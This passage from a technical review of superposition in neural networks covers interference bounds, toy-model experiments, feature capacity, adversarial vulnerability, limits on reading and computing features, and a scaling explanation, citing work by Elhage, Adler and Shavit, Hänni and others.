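The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. To derive the bound, first include the terms with i = j. Write wᵢᵣ for the entry of direction *i* on axis *r*. Multiplying out the squares and grouping the terms by axis gives

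Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all i, j = Σ (w₁ᵣw₁ₛ + … + wₙᵣwₙₛ)² over all axes r, s.

Every term on the right is a square, so leaving out those with r ≠ s cannot increase the total. Each remaining term is the square of Sᵣ = w₁ᵣ² + … + wₙᵣ², the directions' total squared length along axis r. Since each of the n directions has length 1, the m numbers Sᵣ add up to n. The sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal n/m, so it is at least m(n/m)² = n²/m. The n terms with i = j contribute 1 each, so the terms with i ≠ j add up to at least n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m.

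For the pentagon, n = 5 and m = 2, so the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. Each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with squared overlaps of about 0.095 each, and two at 144 degrees, with squared overlaps of about 0.655 each. These four squared overlaps add up to 1.5 per direction, or 7.5 over all five directions, so the pentagon meets the bound exactly. The triangle and the pair in one dimension also meet their bounds exactly, with totals of 1.5 and 2.

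Dividing by the n(n − 1) terms gives the average squared overlap. The largest overlap must be at least the square root of this average, a result known as the Welch bound:

largest |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

For the triangle, the lower bound on the largest overlap is 0.5, and the triangle meets it. For the pentagon, the bound is 0.61, but the largest overlap is 0.81. In a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions with ten times as many features, the bound is about 0.02, so individual overlaps can be far smaller than in these examples.

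The bound still holds when features are read along different directions from those used to write them. Borobia and colleagues prove this for any linear readout that gives each feature its full strength, meaning bᵢ · wᵢ = 1. Without this condition, shrinking every reading would make the interference look small. In the triangle, dividing the readings by 10, 20 and 20 reduces the largest cross-reading to 0.05, but scaling them back up restores it to 0.5.

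Shrinking the readings reduces the error of a linear readout, but only to a limit. When five independent features of equal variance, each measured as a deviation from its average, are arranged as a pentagon, plain dot products give a total error of 7.5 times the variance of one feature. Multiplying every reading by 2/5 lowers the error to 3 times that variance, the minimum for any linear readout. Storing two features perfectly and dropping the other three gives the same error.

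The bound does not limit nonlinear readouts in the same way. It counts squared overlaps, so it treats −0.5 and 0.5 alike. When only one feature is active, ReLU removes the interference from an overlap of −0.5 but not from one of 0.5. The triangle's squared overlaps total 1.5, yet ReLU reads any single active feature without error.

Meeting the bound does not guarantee that features are readable either, a point Borobia and colleagues make with duplicated axes. For four features in a plane, the minimum total is 4. The directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) meet it, but the first and third features are identical in the layer, so no readout can distinguish them. The directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) also have a total of exactly 4, but with p = 0.05, a ReLU readout recovers about 95 per cent of the variance of all four features.

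## What small trained models do with too many features

A network could store extra features using the pair, the triangle or the pentagon, but training might not find these arrangements. Elhage and colleagues tested whether it does by training very small networks on artificial data. They knew every feature in advance and could read its direction from the weights.

### The 2022 experiments

The input x lists the values of *n* features. The network multiplies it by a matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions w₁ to wₙ, and obtains an activation vector h = Wx with only *m* entries. From h it tries to rebuild the input:

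x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Entry *i* of Wᵀh is the dot product wᵢ · h, so the network uses the same direction, wᵢ, to encode feature *i* in h and to recover it. The list b contains one bias per feature.

Each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Training minimises the average of

Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²,

where the importance Iᵢ stands for how much a feature would help a real network with its task. An image classifier that must tell dog breeds apart, for example, gains more from detecting floppy ears than from most other features. In the first experiment Elhage and colleagues used 20 features, five dimensions and Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ, so each feature mattered 30 per cent less than the one before. A version with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave much the same picture.

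Without the ReLU, the network always stored the five most important features along perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active, and used its biases to approximate the average values of the dropped features. As features became rarer, it stored more of them. The less important ones began to share dimensions in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, while the most important kept their own dimensions. When features were very rare, all of them shared dimensions. Some overlaps were then positive, and negative biases removed part of the interference. A smaller network with five features and two dimensions stored two features when all were always active, four when each was active 20 per cent of the time, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, at 10 per cent.

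The loss on an input with a single active feature of value 1 explains this pattern. Added up over all the features, it is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)² over all i ≠ j.

The first sum is the loss from failing to represent features, and the second is the loss from interference. As with the pair and the triangle, negative overlaps add no loss on these inputs because of the ReLU. These inputs make up most of the non-empty inputs when features are rare. If all directions have length 1 and all biases are zero, only the second sum can vary. Minimising it resembles the Thomson problem of finding how electrons that repel one another settle on a sphere.

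The axes of h are arbitrary in this model, so it has no neurons in the strict sense. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained other networks with a second ReLU applied to h itself, using ten features and five neurons. When p was at least 0.5, each neuron represented one feature. Between about 0.2 and 0.5, three features each had their own neuron and three more shared the other two neurons. At 0.04 and below, each feature used a different pair of neurons, so the ten features used all ten possible pairs. These solutions are the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting, although typical runs often gave similar ones.

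### When a feature gets its own dimension

The researchers returned to two features in one dimension to find where the outcome changes. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's importance I from 0.1 to 10, and varied p from 1 down to 0.01. At each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The resulting map, which they call a phase diagram, has three regions. In one the network represents only the first feature, in another the two features share the dimension, and in the third the network represents only the second feature.

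Comparing three candidate solutions gives nearly the same map. If we leave out the bias, their average losses are:

| Weights | Outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | second feature dropped | Ip/3 |
| (0, 1) | first feature dropped | p/3 |
| (1, −1) | dimension shared | (1 + I)p²/6 |

The last row follows because, when both features are active, each reading is too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of that smaller value averages 1/6. For I up to 1, sharing has the lowest loss when p is below 2I/(1 + I). If the features are equally important, that holds for any p below 1. If one is ten times as important as the other, p must be below about 0.18. At a boundary, the best weights switch abruptly from one row to another, as in a first-order phase transition in physics.

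In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath identified a possibility beyond the three candidates. He solved the bias-free case exactly and found a region where both weights are near 1/√2, so each reading is the average of the two features. For equally important features, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the loss from sharing when p exceeds 4/7. A network with a bias can reach the same loss by dropping one feature and guessing its average, so the map depends on details of the model.

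### Fractions of a dimension

Features can share dimensions to different degrees. One measure of a feature's share is

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes j = i. Elhage and colleagues call an equivalent formula the feature's dimensionality, and later work calls Cᵢ its capacity. A stored feature that is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and overlap lowers the figure. The capacities of all the features add up to at most *m*. For directions of length 1, the numerator is 1 and the calculation is short:

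| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Squared overlaps with the others | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 | 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3 × 1/9 = 1/3 | 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5 |

In each row, the number of features times the capacity equals the number of dimensions, so none of the space goes to waste.

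Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As features became rarer, the average number of dimensions per stored feature stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of p instead of falling smoothly, because the features had formed opposite pairs. The capacities of individual features clustered at the values in the table and at 3/8, the capacity of each feature in a square antiprism, a shape with eight corners in three dimensions. Some arrangements combined simpler ones. For example, five features in three dimensions formed a triangle and a pair perpendicular to it, with a capacity of 2/3 for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each in the pair, instead of 3/5 for all five.

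When one feature differs from the rest, these shapes distort at first, and a large enough difference changes the arrangement. In a pentagon with p = 0.05, the other four directions moved away from a feature that became more common and towards one that became rarer. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best network no longer represented it, and the remaining four formed two pairs. Training often stopped at a worse arrangement, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the best result.

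### Capacity as a budget

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats the *m* dimensions as a fixed amount of capacity divided among the features. At the optimum, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions with others. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity reduces the loss faster than this common rate all the way up to 1, and none if it never does.

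They worked this out for a network that computes something instead of rebuilding its input. It must output the single number Σ vᵢfᵢ², where vᵢ acts as the importance of feature *i*, using only *m* neurons that square their inputs. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the average loss is

(κ − 1) Σ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all i ≠ j.

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average of fᵢ⁴. It is high when most of a feature's variance comes from rare, large values. The first sum measures how far each feature's own contribution is from the right strength. The second measures contributions from products fᵢfⱼ, which the correct answer does not contain.

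When κ = 3, the value for a normal distribution, both sums have weight 2. The loss is then twice the squared distance between WᵀW and a diagonal matrix of the importances. The best W keeps the *m* largest importances and drops the rest. Below 3 the result is also all or nothing. Above 3, false products cost less relative to missing contributions, so it can pay to accept some overlap and represent more features. A feature then gets

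- its own dimension if vᵢ ≥ λ,
- no capacity if vᵢ ≤ 2λ/(κ − 1),
- a share of a dimension if vᵢ lies between these limits,

with λ set so that the capacities add up to *m*. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly around zero, κ = 9/(5p), so sharing becomes possible when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.05, κ is 36, and features share if their importance is between about 6 and 100 per cent of λ. The threshold of 3 belongs to this loss and to independent features centred on zero. Shi and colleagues warn against carrying it over to other models without checking those conditions.

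This network puts all its sharing features into one large group instead of many pairs and pentagons. Scherlis and colleagues trace the difference to the lengths of the directions. In any group that uses its dimensions fully, squared length is proportional to capacity. One large group can divide its dimensions among features in any proportion, but that division then fixes their relative lengths. Separate small groups can each have their own scale, but each must fill a whole number of dimensions. The quadratic loss already favours squared lengths proportional to capacity, so using a single group does not increase the loss. The ReLU network seems to benefit more from choosing lengths freely. It also benefits from negative overlaps, whereas the quadratic loss depends only on the squares of overlaps. This difference affects interpretability because small groups allow a choice of axes along which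 each neuron mixes only a few features, while neurons in a large group inevitably mix many.

Ivanov and colleagues developed a way to find such groups from the matrix F = WWᵀ, which doesn't depend on the order of the features. Their example stores "rock", "paper" and "scissors" as a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" as a pair on a line perpendicular to it. F stretches every vector in the plane by a factor of 3/2 and every vector on the line by a factor of 2. The plane and the line are eigenspaces of F, because F stretches all the vectors in each by the same factor. A feature whose direction has length 1 and lies in an eigenspace has a capacity of 1 divided by that factor, which is 2/3 for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each feature in the pair.

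They prove that when the capacities add up to *m*, every feature lies in a single eigenspace. Scherlis and colleagues had already proved that such a W splits into perpendicular groups. The spectral theory adds a classification of the shapes by their symmetries, and a measure of how each column of any weight matrix divides its squared length among eigenspaces. But the eigenspaces alone do not separate every group. For example, two perpendicular pairs both have a factor of 2, so the plane that contains them is a single eigenspace of F.

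### Features that occur together

Real features are seldom independent. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on some features that were always active together and others that never were. Features that never occurred together were represented in opposite directions, where their interference does no harm, while features that occurred together became perpendicular if there was room. One network represented 20 features in ten dimensions, split into two sets of ten whose members occurred together, and the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular.

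When a network had only two dimensions for three pairs of co-occurring features, it placed the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more common, the pairs merged one after another. For each merged pair, the network stored only the sum of the two features' values and lost the difference between them.

Prieto and colleagues replaced the artificial data with word statistics from Wikipedia. Each of their 10,000 features records whether a common word appears in a passage, and the network must reconstruct all the features. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by topic. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. To read all *n* features at full strength and filter out interference, the network needs directions of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to about *n*. If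 the network stores only the *m* main patterns of co-occurrence, the total is just *m*, which is 50 times smaller with 200 dimensions. Weight decay therefore favours directions that follow the correlations.

In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. Context helped the network recover the word "Beatles". The network could barely recover it when it was the only word in the input, but in real passages the R² was above 0.5. The other words improved the reading in 81 per cent of the test passages that contained "Beatles", while the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false readings in similar passages without it.

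The same correlations between features can produce different arrangements in networks of different widths. For twelve artificial features correlated in a ring, ReLU networks with fewer than six dimensions reproduced the ring. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged the features in opposite pairs, and those with twelve gave each feature its own dimension.

Features can form a circle without being correlated. Networks that learn clock-style addition arrange numbers in a circle, although no two numbers occur together more often than others in the training data. The networks use the sine and cosine of an angle to compute the sum. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the directions for those values, accuracy was 94 per cent. When they removed those directions, it fell to 3 per cent. Interpreting a shape in the activation vectors therefore requires looking at both the data and the task.

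### Jumps during training

The arrangements form in sudden jumps. Elhage and colleagues tracked each feature's capacity in a network that ended with all its features in opposite pairs. Capacities stayed level for long stretches, then jumped to new values, and some features swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments. In another network, with two co-occurring sets of three features and three dimensions, training first reached the solution a linear network would learn. It then passed through several distinct shapes and often ended in an octahedron, with features from different sets opposite each other. The researchers suspect that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many small jumps like these, but they did not test this.

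These jumps make checkpoints harder to compare, because a feature's direction and its overlaps with other features can change abruptly even though the data and the feature itself stay the same.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) compares the jumps with a different kind of transition, which involves no training steps. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as it sees more data. With N examples, it favours the region of weights with the smallest value of approximately

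N × L + λ log N,

where L is the region's loss and λ, here the learning coefficient, measures its complexity. (This λ has no connection with the one in the capacity budget.) With little data, a simple region can win despite a higher loss. As N grows, the loss term takes over. A region with loss L₂ and coefficient λ₂ overtakes a simpler one with L₁ and λ₁ at about

N / log N = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (L₁ − L₂).

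For six features in two dimensions, every jump observed in training lowered the loss and raised the learning coefficient. A Bayesian transition would go in the same direction as data accumulates, and the researchers' calculations support a Bayesian counterpart for some of the jumps. The match is not exact, because the formula omits constant terms and holds only for large N.

### Adversarial examples

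An adversarial example is an input with a small change that someone has chosen to make a network fail. Superposition offers an opening for such changes. The reading of feature *i*, before the bias and ReLU, is Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ, so every overlapping feature is a way to alter it. A change of length η to the input can shift this reading by at most

η √(Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²) = η / √Cᵢ

when wᵢ has length 1. The squared error can therefore reach η²/Cᵢ if the ReLU lets the change through. That is twice as much for a feature in a pair as for one with its own dimension, and 2.5 times as much for one in a pentagon.

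Elhage and colleagues measured vulnerability to adversarial changes of up to a tenth of the average input length. This vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training on such attacks reduced superposition, but removing it completely required attacks of 80 per cent of the input length. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that a negative bias protects only against limited interference. Ordinary inputs rarely cause enough interference to exceed the bias, but an attacker can by slightly activating many overlapping features that all push the same output in the same direction.

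*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) reports more controlled tests on classifiers that compress their input linearly before scoring each class. If E is the compressing matrix and w_a and w_b are the directions for reading classes *a* and *b*, the input change that most favours *a* over *b* points along Eᵀ(w_a − w_b). According to Shi and colleagues, attacks found by following the gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the number of dimensions equalled the number of classes, the directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. This control also changes the network's capacity, so it does not completely isolate the effect of overlap.

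The tests also help explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Stevinson and colleagues trained ten networks on each kind of data and compared the angles between their class directions. With six classes in two dimensions, the correlation of these angles between networks averaged 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated. The correlated inputs forced the networks into similar arrangements, and the share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5 to 98 per cent.

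Evidence from larger networks is less direct. In vision transformers, the link between attacks and interference grew stronger as the researchers narrowed the layer before the classifier. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples, and report signs of less superposition in more robust image classifiers. But according to Shi and colleagues, Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features differently and found that this number can rise with robustness. Superposition can make small networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, but nobody has shown how much of the vulnerability it explains in large ones.

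### What carries over to large models

Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to show superposition and a mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. They were much less sure about the geometry and the jumps. Their model fits some earlier observations. For example, later layers of InceptionV1 contain a larger share of polysemantic neurons, which makes sense if those layers detect rarer things. This support is indirect because polysemantic neurons have other possible causes.

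The trade-off between representing a feature and tolerating interference is the result most likely to carry over to language models, because it requires only that room be limited and that features differ in value. The exact boundaries in the phase diagram are less likely to carry over, since Scherlis and colleagues found that they change with the activation function, even for networks this small. The toy networks must also reconstruct every feature on a list, whereas a language model can leave out whatever does not help it predict text. A fraction such as 2/5 is also hard to look for in a language model, because calculating Cᵢ requires the directions of all the features that overlap with feature *i*.

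Clusters and circles have better support than the regular shapes. Researchers have found both of them in language models, and word statistics alone can produce them. The regular shapes depend on the assumption that features are separate and have one direction each, but Shi and colleagues point out that language models represent some quantities along curves.

Elhage and colleagues argued that mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each token, should use less superposition because adding neurons requires little extra computation. Researchers could now test this prediction on large models, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of it.

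## How many features a layer can hold, read out and compute with

Small trained networks show which arrangements of features training can find, but not how many features a layer with thousands of dimensions could hold. That number depends on what "hold" means. Such a layer has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. Reading the features back requires more dimensions than giving each one a direction, especially when many are active at once, and computing new features from them requires even more. Papers use "capacity" for all three limits, which all differ from the per-feature capacity Cᵢ of the toy models.

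### Nearly perpendicular directions

Only *m* directions in an *m*-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular, but if we allow each pair a small overlap of at most μ, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *m*. Garg and colleagues give the standard proof, which uses randomly drawn directions.

Each direction gets *m* entries, and a coin toss makes each entry either 1/√m or −1/√m. Every direction then has length 1, and the dot product of two directions is the average of *m* random signs, which is usually close to zero. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, says that its size exceeds μ with a probability of at most 2 exp(−mμ²/2). Since there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the chance that any pair overlaps too much is below n² exp(−mμ²/2). If this number is at most 1, some outcome of the coin tosses must have no bad pair. A suitable set of directions therefore exists whenever

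n ≤ exp(mμ²/4).

With 2,048 dimensions and a maximum overlap of μ = 0.2, this guarantees about 780 million directions, and doubling the dimensions squares that number. Lowering μ to 0.1 reduces the guarantee to 167 directions, fewer than the 2,048 perpendicular directions available. Halving the allowed overlap requires four times as many dimensions to guarantee the same number of directions.

### Reading with one linear map

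Small overlaps between pairs of features don't guarantee an accurate reading, because interference from several active features can add up. If 20 other features are active and each overlaps by 0.2 with the one we want to read, the error can reach 4, while the feature's own value is at most 1.

Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be for one fixed set of reading directions to recover every feature to within ε whenever at most *k* features are active, with values between −1 and 1. One way to guarantee this is to keep every overlap below ε/k, which keeps the total interference below ε. The width in the packing formula grows as 1/μ², so setting μ = ε/k gives a sufficient width of 4k² log n / ε², where log is the natural logarithm.

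They also proved that no cleverer choice of directions does much better. The width must be at least proportional to

(k² / log k) × log(n/k)

for a fixed ε. The proof looks at the *n* × *n* table whose entry (i, j) is the response of reading direction *i* to feature *j*. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1. The table comes from multiplying two matrices through only *m* dimensions, so its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most *m*. A known theorem says that a table with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere has a high rank. If *m* is too small, every sufficiently large group of features must therefore contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.

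If every large group contains such a pair, Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, shows that there are enough pairs for some feature to have at least 2*k* others that strongly interfere with it. At least *k* of these push its reading in the same direction. When those *k* features are active and the feature itself is absent, its reading is off by more than ε.

This bound holds even when a feature's reading and writing directions differ, and they can differ a great deal. Suppose each feature starts with a single vector of length 1 for both reading and writing, and these vectors are nearly perpendicular. We then add 3u to every writing direction and 3v to every reading direction, where u and v are vectors of length 1 that are nearly perpendicular to each other and to all the others. The readings hardly change, but any two writing directions now have a cosine similarity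 of about 0.9, while the cosine similarity between each feature's reading and writing directions is only about 0.1. Features can therefore be easy to read even when their writing directions are very similar. Garg and colleagues show that this cannot happen if all the reading and writing vectors have lengths close to 1 and the permitted error is small.

### Sparse optimisation and typical inputs

A readout that solves an optimisation problem for each input can work with far fewer dimensions. Many lists of feature values can produce the same activation vector. Basis pursuit picks the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which favours lists with few active features. The rule that recovered 1, 0.4 and 0 from the triangle was basis pursuit restricted to non-negative values, since it chose the combination with the smallest total among all those that give the same point.

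Basis pursuit recovers every combination of *k* active features exactly if every small group of feature directions behaves almost as though its members were perpendicular. Suitable random directions meet this condition with a width of about k log(n/k). For a million possible features, the formulas give:

| Readout | Formula for the width | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map, enough | k² log n | 1,400 | 5,500 |
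| One linear map, at least | (k²/log k) log(n/k) | 500 | 1,400 |
| Sparse optimisation, enough | k log(n/k) | 120 | 220 |

These figures leave out the constants in front of each formula, so they show how the requirements grow but not how wide a real layer must be. For example, with k = 20 and an error of up to 1/2, the limit for telling a 0 from a 1, the full formula for the first row gives about 88,000 dimensions instead of 5,500.

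However, basis pursuit usually needs many steps, whereas a neuron in the next layer reads a direction in one. A network could spread those steps over several layers, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out this kind of iterative recovery. The proof does not show whether trained language models do so.

One linear map may also do better in practice than the k² bound suggests, because the bound covers the worst combination of features. On a typical input, some interference is positive and some is negative, so much of it cancels. The total then grows roughly with √k instead of k. For random directions, no added noise and any one set of *k* active features, Vompa proves that a width of

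(2k / ε²) × log(2n/δ)

keeps all the readings within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a million features with k = 20, ε = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, that is about 3,100 dimensions. The 88,000 dimensions protect every combination at once, while the 3,100 allow some combinations to fail.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for features that are 0 or 1 and a readout with a bias and ReLU. With suitable directions, the readout can identify up to about m/log n active features when they are chosen at random, but only about √m if it must work for every combination. The random case seems the better guide to a language model, which doesn't have to handle every combination of a million features. But real features do not occur together at random, and an attacker can look for combinations on which the readout fails.

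### Computing new features

A network must also compute new features from the ones it reads. Theorists usually study the AND of two features a and b, which is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute it as ReLU(a + b − 1). If each AND has its own neuron, a million ANDs need a million neurons.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit on how far sharing neurons can reduce this number. Their proof considers a family of tasks. Each task specifies a list of n′ pairs of input features, and the network must output the AND of each pair in the listed order. The same architecture must handle every list, with only its weights changing.

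Different lists require different weights, and the same n′ pairs can be listed in n′! orders, so the weights must have at least n′! possible settings. Specifying one setting takes log₂(n′!) bits, or roughly n′ log₂ n′. If the network has a fixed number of *m* × *m* weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, its weights hold a number of bits proportional to m². The width must therefore be at least proportional to √(n′ log n′), so a width of *m* allows at most about m²/log m new features.

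For a million ANDs, the count is about 18.5 million bits. At 16 bits per weight, this would fill a matrix with about 1,075 rows and 1,075 columns. The width needed just to store which few of the million outputs are active is exponentially smaller than the width needed to compute them. It grows with log n′, which is about 14 here before constants.

The proof allows for the mistakes that real networks make. Adler and Shavit choose a large set of lists, any two of which have different correct outputs on many inputs. A network that is right on most inputs for one list cannot also be right on most inputs for another, so it still needs different weights for each list.

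Much of the count behind the bound comes from the order of the outputs, which may not matter to the next layer. If the outputs can come in any order and some errors are allowed, the proof guarantees only about n′ bits, though this still implies a width of about √n′. Shi and colleagues also stress that the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list in the family. A network built for one particular list can be much smaller.

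Adler and Shavit nearly reach their bound with a network of about √n′ log n′ neurons, for inputs with at most two active features. They assign each AND a random set of neurons, which may overlap with other sets. Both of the AND's input features feed into its set, and a bias of −1 keeps the neurons off unless both features are active. Input features that take part in very many ANDs need a different arrangement. The required width grows exponentially with the number of active features, so the construction is practical only for very sparse inputs.

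### One network for all pairs

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied one fixed task, computing the ANDs of all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of *n* features. In their network, each neuron connects to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1. It outputs 0 if at most one of its features is active, 1 if two are, 2 if three are, and so on. To read the AND of two features, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

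Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each connected to any given feature with probability 0.1. Two features then share about 100 neurons. If features *a*, *b* and *c* are active, the readings are on average:

- 1.1 for the pair *a* and *b*, because all 100 shared neurons output at least 1 and about ten of them also connect to *c*;
- 0.2 for *a* and an absent feature, because some of their shared neurons also connect to *b* or *c*;
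- 0.03 for two absent features.

A threshold of 1/2 separates the first case from the others. With 1,000 features, these 10,000 neurons would handle all 499,500 pairs of features, although chance variation in the connections would cause some misreadings.

Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the number of neurons needed to get every pair right grows only as a power of log n. If the input features are themselves in superposition, their theorem gives about √n neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. But the logarithm is raised to the eighth power, and Shi and colleagues calculate that this factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features, so the theorem has little bearing on networks of realistic size.

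Computing about n²/2 ANDs with a width of √n does not contradict Adler and Shavit's limit, which would require a width of more than *n*, because the tasks differ. Computing all pairs is a single task, so the weights do not have to encode a choice among many lists of pairs. The readout for each pair also lies outside the network, so it does not count towards the width.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every AND readable by a linear map. A probe that detects the AND of two concepts may therefore have found something that would be there even if the network had never been trained.

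### Do trained networks compute this way?

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might never produce them. In an early positive example from Elhage and colleagues, a small network learned to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. Shi and colleagues describe one way the network corrects errors. When one neuron wrongly excites an unrelated output, a second neuron pushes that output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

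In a more controversial example from 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs. Most inputs were zero at any one time, and the others lay between −1 and 1. The obvious solution is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the rest. The average squared error is then 1/6 for an ignored input when it is active, or 0.083 per input over all 100. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that its 50 neurons were computing 100 functions in superposition.

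Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a different cause. The network of Braun and colleagues first wrote its inputs along 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a residual connection copied them straight to the output. Because the random directions overlapped slightly, the copy of each input contained a little of the others. The neurons had to correct for this, which made their real target

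y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M records the overlaps. The second term is a purely linear mixture of the inputs.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with a nonzero M also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it with M set to zero. The advantage grew with the size of M up to a point, and the neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 directions that mattered most to M. This is strong evidence that M caused the low loss, although their hand-built solution based on M did not fully match the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single training runs.

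Removing the mixture showed that this network was not computing in superposition, but it did not rule out that training could produce such computation in other networks. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) kept the 50 neurons and 100 inputs, but removed the residual connection and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of the error instead of its square.

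The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily than the square does. Suppose a network can have errors of either 0 and 1 on two features or 0.8 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so the squared loss is lower when the network gets one feature right and ignores the other. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so the fourth-power loss is lower when the network treats both alike.

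Accordingly, the networks trained with squared error computed half the functions well and ignored the others. Those trained with the fourth power of the error, or with any other exponent above 2 that the researchers tried, computed all 100 about equally well. The fourth-power loss of the obvious solution was about 28 times that of the trained network.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also explained how the network did this. Each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these combinations. The output weights nearly invert the input weights. To test this explanation, they placed the activations that one feature produced on the neurons of another. The network's strongest output switched to the second feature for every pair they tested. They also built a network from the list of combinations and three numbers, and its loss was only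 13 per cent higher than the original's.

This is good evidence that training can find a shared code much like the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. The code is approximate because its outputs are systematically too small, which limits interference in the many inactive outputs. The result comes from a one-layer network trained on a simple task, with a loss that developers do not use for language models. Squared error does not always prevent neurons from being shared, since the absolute-value network shared its neurons under that loss. Whether training finds such a code seems to depend on the task, the architecture and the loss together. Nobody has yet reverse-engineered an equally clear case in a large language model.

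### Superposition and the benefit of width

Larger language models predict text better, and their loss falls roughly as a power of their size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that overlapping directions partly explain this.

In a layer of width *m*, the squares of a random length-1 direction's dot products with *m* perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/*m*. Its squared overlap with another random direction is therefore also 1/*m* on average. If the loss comes mainly from such overlaps, doubling the width should halve it. The lower bound on total overlap also roughly halves when there are many more features than dimensions.

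Liu and colleagues tested this in a version of the toy model where some features are more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay. Ordinary decay left the rare features out, while a reversed version pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, so the network stored them all.

With little superposition, the loss came from the features that the network left out, so how fast it fell as the width *m* grew depended on how common those features were. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss should fall as 1/m^(α−1). With α = 1.2, doubling the width would reduce the loss by only 13 per cent. With strong superposition, the loss fell approximately as 1/m for a wide range of frequencies. The exception was when frequencies dropped very steeply. The rare features then had large overlaps, and the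 exponent increased with α and was about 2(α − 1).

They then compared the prediction with four families of openly available language models. According to Shi and colleagues, the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. At that rate, doubling the width reduces the width-dependent part of the loss by about 47 per cent, rather than the predicted 50 per cent. Token frequencies also fell within the range where the toy model predicts an exponent near 1.

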